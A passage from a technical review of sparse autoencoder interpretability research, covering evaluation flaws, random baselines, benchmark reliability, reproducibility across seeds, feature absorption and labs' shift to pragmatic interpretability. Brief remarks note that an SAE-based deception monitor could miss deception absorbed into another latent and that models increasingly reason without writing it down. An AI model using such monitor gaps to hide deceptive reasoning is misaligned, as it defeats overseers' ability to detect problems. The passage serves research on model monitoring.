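*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., September 2026) proposes studying such concepts directly. It defines a model-native space, which contains every distinction the model represents and uses, and a human-interpretable space, which contains only those distinctions that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. It calls the remaining distinctions "xeno-representations".

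Pierucci and colleagues also separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. A researcher might locate a structure in the activations, measure when it is active and predict what happens when it changes, without knowing what it represents. They would look for structures that researchers can find repeatedly and that affect the model when changed, but whose descriptions are weak or unstable. The usual scoring of SAEs would discard such latents.

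Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts, which is puzzling if models can organise information in so many ways. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the search methods are part of the reason. Most of these methods start from a concept people already have, and researchers commonly judge even the unsupervised ones by whether they can give the results readable labels. The features in published work are therefore a biased sample of what models contain.

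Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to support the idea of xeno-representations, which don't match human concepts. A system with N possible internal states has 2^N possible yes-or-no properties, since each property picks out some subset of the states. Twenty states allow more than a million properties, and a real network has far more than anyone could describe. But Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary groupings of states that no model uses. The argument therefore shows that xeno-representations are possible, not that trained models have any. They expect a large overlap between models' representations and human concepts, because models learn mostly from what people write, and they treat the size of the remainder as an open empirical question.

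### Which latents people look at

Nobody can read through a dictionary of millions of latents, so people see a selection, and striking examples spread furthest. SAE researchers parodied the risk of being misled by such examples in an April Fools' post, where they read one latent's activation strengths as Morse code and found a plea to be let out of the box.

Researchers usually judge a latent by the texts that activate it most strongly, which can mislead even when presented honestly. The critic of the strong feature hypothesis examined how small language models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judged by their strongest examples, many of these latents appeared to represent something narrower than they did in that computation.

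Choosing latents at random prevents hand-picking, but it gives every latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how unequal latents are across hundreds of SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation strength on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. A random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 70,000 has about a 3% chance of including any of its ten most frequently active latents.

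The latents with the largest shares of the activation strength were also less interpretable than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates of one another. An average over all latents hides this. A large share doesn't prove that a latent has a large effect on the model's output, which would require an experiment such as ablation. But anyone who uses an SAE to explain a particular input will encounter these latents often.

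The choice of test text also affects whether a test exposes errors in a description. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then correctly predict that the latent stays off throughout, and would pass the test despite omitting Los Angeles.

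### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE's latents come from the text and not from anything the model learned, an SAE should find describable latents even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three kinds of random version:

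- In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- The last was the model as it stood before training began.

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the same word had appeared before.

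They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version and sampled 100 latents at random from each. A language model generated a description of each latent, then classified highlighted tokens in passages by whether they fitted the description. The control scored close to chance. The random models scored far above chance and, in many settings, about as well as the trained model. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

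The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, which gave noticeably worse latents when scrambled. It also fits with an informal experiment on the smallest Pythia model, where SAEs trained on randomised feed-forward layers found some latents for single words, such as "man", and a great many with no visible pattern.

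A random network can produce describable latents because it still treats the same token consistently. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and the entries of z are their strengths. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same. So a random layer can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

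They did find one difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. Such latents score well because they are easy to describe accurately, and the score doesn't measure whether a description is interesting.

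### Dictionaries of random directions

Instead of randomising the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and used dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
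- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets each one move a limited distance.
- The frozen encoder gives each latent random reading weights. Training adjusts its threshold and the direction it writes.

In their summary, they report that these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent can detect a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers copy some latents' strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

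No single baseline achieved all three scores. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at causal editing. The 0.73 for causal editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. The 0.87 for interpretability comes from a single training run and also appears to be the soft-frozen decoder's, although the paper gives 0.88 elsewhere. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

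"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the random start and t is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the latent can end up at

w = 0.8 r + 0.6 t

The cosine similarity between w and t is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent's similarity to a chosen feature can be about thirty times what is typical by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 37 degrees of any given feature. That rules out a close match between a latent and the feature, but not substantial alignment. The encoder can still learn exactly when the feature is present, and the interpretability score depends only on when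 a latent is active.

They also tried tighter limits. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced the maximum size of the new part of the direction from 0.6 to 0.31, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They take this as further evidence that the score depends little on what an SAE has learned. But when the random directions could not move at all, the score was 0.56, so a small amount of movement accounts for most of the improvement. The soft-frozen result is therefore stronger evidence that an SAE can score well with little learning than with none.

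An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen version. After 5% of its training, one SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they began. If SAEs generally learn this way, it could help explain why those with different random starting points end up with partly different latents.

Fully trained SAEs did better than the baselines overall. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. But the advantage was often small. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some latent will track almost any common concept fairly well, so a good probing score is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

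### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

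When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance.

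TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, so the activations held enough information to find them. The other designs' poorer recovery therefore can't be attributed to the data. TopK's result also shows that reconstruction reveals little about recovery. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, however, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature like "golden retriever" can appear only when a general one like "dog" does. The paper recommends using SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real models presumably have more features than any SAE has latents.

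None of the designs tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested subset of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own, recovered features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

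Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. They used their own training settings and a different measure of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also did not include TopK in their comparison. Even when the right answers are known, it is hard to say which design is best.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are sparse directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. But a design that passes may still fail on a real model whose variables are not sparse directions. Because this kind of synthetic data is built to match what SAE designers expect, it can't test whether their expectations are right.

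### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons of SAEs on real models use SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether SAEBench scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, distinguish similar SAEs, and match the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two of the tests did badly. One trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender removes the bias. The other checks whether removing the latents for one category makes the classifier worse at that category but not at others. In versions that remove the 500 most relevant latents, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

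The automated interpretability score was quite repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and two single runs would need to differ by about 0.016 to count as reliably different. For sparse probing with one latent, they would need to differ by about 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' results. Their figures are averages over three runs, which reduces the noise, but their own test also found no significant difference.

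A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check several of the scores against synthetic data, but could not check automated interpretability this way because no words describe the made-up features. This makes automated interpretability, the score that depends most on human language, one of the hardest to validate.

Chanin also trained four variants of the same design three times each to test which scores could reliably distinguish them. Only 7 of 34 could. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which the synthetic tests show is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. Two come from an improved version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and the last comes from the causal editing test. On several of the other scores, a different variant ranked best in each of the three training runs.

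Chanin considers the improved probing test the most reliable of those he examined. However, each of its datasets tests for a concept that people chose in advance. The test can show that an SAE separates those concepts well, but it can't detect a variable that is important to the model's computation if nobody thought to label it.

### Defences of SAEs

An SAE can be good even if a score fails to distinguish it from a bad one. Heap and colleagues say their results do not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models, and that an SAE trained on a random network may be correctly describing the simple computation that network performs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say they are criticizing how SAEs are evaluated, not SAEs themselves. These points are fair, but the early case for SAEs is now weaker because much of it rested on scores of this kind.

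Heap and colleagues compared randomly chosen latents, rather than hand-picked examples, and found that their activity spread over more tokens in later layers only if the model had been trained. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Both results suggest that SAEs pick up something the model has learned, but they don't show that individual latents are the variables it uses.

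Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, defend SAEs by separating tasks in which people name a concept in advance from tasks in which the concepts are still unknown. They argue that the disappointing results come from the first kind. In one large evaluation, SAE latents did not improve on classifiers that read the model's activations directly, across 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players. In another, with 500 concepts, asking the model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with an SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and at steering because the model is already good at following instructions.

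In their view, SAEs have succeeded at tasks where researchers want to find out what the concepts are. In one project, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for latents that predicted how much readers engaged with each headline. In another, they examined which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem. An SAE helps with both tasks by supplying a long list of candidate concepts, which a classifier for a known concept can't do.

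The objection about bushes doesn't apply to someone studying headlines, because a latent that reflects only the data is what they need. It does apply to someone studying how a model writes a poem, who needs the model's own variables, and an SAE's list of candidates may not include them. Peng and colleagues also define a concept by a description in natural language, so their method can't find the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about, though it can find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

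## Whether there is one right dictionary to recover

If a language model computes with a definite set of features, separate attempts to identify them should mostly find the same features. Researchers can test this without knowing what the features are by training several SAEs on one model and comparing their dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units break down into smaller ones). SAEs meet none of these conditions, but it is less clear whether this is because SAEs are flawed or because canonical units don't exist.

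### Different random starts

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. To match them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This standard is fairly lenient, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

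Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained with different random seeds on a feed-forward layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training SAEs with more seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

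Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but any single SAE evidently misses some patterns that people can describe.

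The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared other designs:

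| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

These SAEs agree more than those of Paulo and Belrose. One likely reason is that only the decoder direction has to match. Another is that the dictionaries are smaller. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

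ReLU SAEs agree most across random starts, but they need many more active latents than TopK SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Agreement also doesn't make a dictionary correct. Principal component analysis has no random start, so it returns the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. In the colour-and-shape case, the L1 penalty always favours merged latents, so ReLU SAEs could all learn the same wrong dictionary.

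### What a small dictionary leaves out

To test whether dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a procedure they call stitching. For their two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, it works like this:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, label the latent "novel". Otherwise, label it a "reconstruction latent", which mostly covers something the smaller SAE already represents.
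3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time, so that each contributes to the reconstruction.
4. Swap the reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Simply adding them would count the same information twice.

One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error averaged 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose only about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

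Adding novel latents usually lowered the smaller SAE's error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information, not just storing it more coarsely. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure with larger and larger SAEs, moving in small steps from 768 latents to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average in every phase. These results are good evidence that small dictionaries describe the activations incompletely, but they don't show whether GPT-2 itself has a variable for "make sure", because the test measures only reconstruction.

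### Latents that come apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both the "blue" and "square" latents. Leask and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents of a large SAE break down into parts. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each direction from about four of them on average.

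A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for Germany, famous people, science, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns generally make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents also closely matched the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

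The latents of a large SAE are often not atomic, but the meta-SAE only partly breaks them down. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may be a sum of general parts plus something specific to Einstein. The breakdown also doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses "Germany" and "science" separately or whether its later layers use the Einstein direction as a whole.

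### A general latent that goes silent

An SAE can have a latent for a general feature that fails to activate on some inputs where the feature is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trace this to features that form a hierarchy. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both whenever the word appears, unless the "short" latent also writes the "starts with S" direction. In that case the general latent can stay off, and the SAE reconstructs the activation just as well with one active latent instead of two.

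The researchers call this feature absorption. It saves as much as a merged "blue square" latent does, but it needs no extra latents, because the SAE already has one for "short". The general latent ends up meaning "starts with S, except in the word 'short'".

One simulation of absorption used four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating on inputs that contained the specific feature, and the specific feature's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

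They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. A linear probe trained on the model's activations at that word gave a direction for each letter. In one SAE on an early layer, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such words fairly well. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

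Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But on "short" it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from its direction.

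This experiment is more informative than most tests of SAEs because it establishes that the S direction affects the model's answer. Yet the latent that seems to represent that direction does not activate on "short". A monitor that relies on a deception latent could similarly miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. Their measure counts only the clearest cases, in which the general latent does not activate and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

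Peng and colleagues, who proposed the theory of atomic features, predict that general latents will return if the dictionary grows large enough. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected nearly all inputs that began with the letter "a". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected only 24% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", because more specific latents fired instead. In much larger SAEs, a good general latent reappeared.

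However, the general latent never disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. They suggest that too tight a limit on active latents, rather than dictionary size, may be the main cause of splitting.

### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value and that SAEs learn the wrong features if researchers set it too low or too high. Researchers often choose L0 by preference instead, using a lower value for simpler descriptions or a higher one for better reconstructions.

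A low L0 can cause an SAE to mix the directions of correlated features in one latent. Suppose feature B is present, with strength 1, in 40% of all inputs but in 60% of those that contain feature A. The decoder's constant vector can supply the average amount of B, which is 0.4. If L0 is too low for the SAE to activate a latent for B as well as one for A, the amount of B that minimizes squared error when A is present is 0.6. Adding 0.2 of B's direction to A's latent therefore lowers the average squared error on inputs that contain A from 0.28 to 0.24. If B were present in only 20% of those inputs, the best addition would be −0.2.

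The simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* follow this pattern. One had five features, with an average of two present at a time, and the fifth tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers started another SAE from the correct answer but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer and mixed some of the fifth feature into each of the other four latents. When they made the correlation negative, training mixed in a negative amount instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly subtract a little of "Harry Potter".

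In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers compared a trained SAE with one built from the correct features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average reconstruction error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it to 11 during training worked well, but starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

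The correct L0 for real models is unknown, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of it. If latents share pieces of the same features, their decoder directions should resemble one another more. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this resemblance rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. An L0 of around 200 was also where the SAEs were best at detecting known concepts with a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The resemblance sometimes barely changes over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the best one. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in the Gemma SAEs seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

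Raising L0 has so far made SAEs trained from different seeds agree less, but it should make them agree more if a low L0 caused most of their disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12% as the number of active latents went from 32 to 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. This trend could still reverse closer to the correct L0, but these results don't suggest that a low L0 is the main cause. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that absorption is the main cause, since it becomes less common as more latents are active.

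### More training data

Different SAEs might also converge if they trained on enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used much the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was:

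| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction improved much less, because it was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore perform nearly equally well on their training task while sharing almost no latents.

These figures measure how quickly SAEs approach one reference, not whether two SAEs each trained on 500 million tokens would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. If so, SAEs that start from different weights might agree less.

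Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds and used much more data. As training went from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in their GPT-2 SAEs fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still growing slowly.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of a dataset and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features as the dataset grows. Three conditions concern the training setup, the data and whether training gets close to the best solution. The fourth is that all the best solutions contain the same features, so the theorem assumes a unique dictionary and can't show that one exists.

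### Three explanations for the disagreement

Differences between SAEs trained on the same model might arise because the model has no unique set of features, because it has one that training fails to find, or because several dictionaries describe the activations equally well. Each explanation has some support, and different explanations may apply to different latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results favour the idea that several dictionaries can be equally good, at least for the unstable latents. Individually, these latents rarely reappeared when an SAE was trained with another seed, but together, the unstable latents of one SAE covered much the same part of the activation space as those of another. Similarly, any position on a flat map can be described using either north and east or northeast and northwest as the two directions.

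They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions scattered through the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently recovered the 80. The latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the SAEs agreed fairly well on the plane. The pattern is less clear in real SAEs. GPT-2's unstable latents cover a region with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large region is less impressive than agreement on a plane.

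The artificial example also shows that disagreement between SAEs is weak evidence against the existence of a true set of features. The researchers chose the directions of the 20 features in the plane, and the SAEs still failed to agree on them.

The unstable latents also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing stable latents. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents were also more often about fragments of words, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

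Other evidence suggests that the stable latents reflect something real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still got high interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished trained from random models in a case where interpretability scores did not.

Peng and colleagues make the most direct case for a unique set. Their theory predicts that an SAE will recover a feature if it is common enough compared with all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. Small SAEs should therefore find the most common features, and larger ones should find those plus rarer ones. In the embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component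 analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 30% than it seems to. Peng and colleagues started from small dictionaries, which should contain mostly common features, whereas the 30% comes from dictionaries of 131,000 latents, many of them for rare patterns. SAEs may reliably find a core of common features, while the rest of the dictionary depends on chance.

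Even latents that appear with every training seed might not be the variables the model computes with, because activations alone don't determine those variables. Reproducibility is a useful filter, since a latent that appears with only one seed is a poor candidate, but the latents that pass still need to be tested against the model's later computations.

Some methods try to reduce the disagreement between SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Matryoshka and archetypal SAEs instead change the structure of the dictionary.

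### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Many researchers reply that finding the one right dictionary is unnecessary. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. For example, someone looking for individual chemical elements may need a larger dictionary than someone looking for broad topics.

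This works when the task has its own measure of success. For example, a latent that helps to detect fraudulent emails can be judged by its accuracy on new emails, whether or not another seed would have found it. Ghosh and colleagues similarly recommend using less training data when researchers need only good overall performance, and explicitly checking reproducibility when they want to draw conclusions from individual latents.

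The reply is much weaker for the original goal of listing a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. A safety case built on such a list needs evidence that the list is complete and that its entries are active whenever they should be. Stitching and absorption cast doubt on both. Steering may suffer too, since *Sparse but Wrong* argues that changing a latent that mixes several features can push a model towards combinations of features it never encountered in training. This could explain some of the disappointing results from steering.

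Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, which put a model's internals to practical use rather than only describing them. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It would try to solve problems that suited its skills and mattered directly for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress with experiments. A talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems and have testable results.

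Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularise SAEs, described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that the team needs to investigate cases in which models have already behaved badly.

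These decisions are weak evidence about whether a right dictionary exists. Anthropic's reasons concern the urgency of present safety problems as much as the difficulty of a complete account, and a team could believe in canonical features and still decide that finding them would take too long. Work on SAEs also continued after the change of direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a project on SAEs that average over whole turns of a conversation, and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

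## Changing the assumed shape of features

The most cautious redesigns keep the SAE's training goal of rebuilding activations from a few latents and change only the form a feature can take. In an ordinary SAE, each feature is a single direction, features have no hierarchy, and the encoder computes each feature's strength in one step from one token. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions, usually to fix an error they had traced to it.

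### What each encoder can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that choosing an encoder means assuming a shape for the features. An encoder computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each latent. Most designs then replace the resulting list of numbers with the nearest list in some permitted set, which is called a projection. A ReLU SAE permits any list without negative numbers, and a TopK SAE also requires that at most k entries are nonzero. For example, ReLU turns 2, −1 and 0.5 into 2, 0 and 0.5, while TopK with k = 1 turns them into 2, 0 and 0. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function, which is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

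The permitted set limits where in the activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others, a property called linear separability. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the highest values stay active, so each latent is active in a set of wedge-shaped regions. This SAE can isolate concepts only if they differ in angle and, because k is the same for every input, have about the same number of dimensions.

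Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or at 3, so no single latent can isolate the middle concept. A TopK latent can't isolate it either if the offsets are zero, because doubling an activation doubles every latent's pre-activation, so the same latents are selected. Hindupur and colleagues cite a similar case in trained networks, "onion" features, which depend on an activation's magnitude as well as its direction.

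They tested the effect on clusters of artificial points, each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which equals 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a linearly separable cluster but at most 0.5 on one that was not separable. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters.

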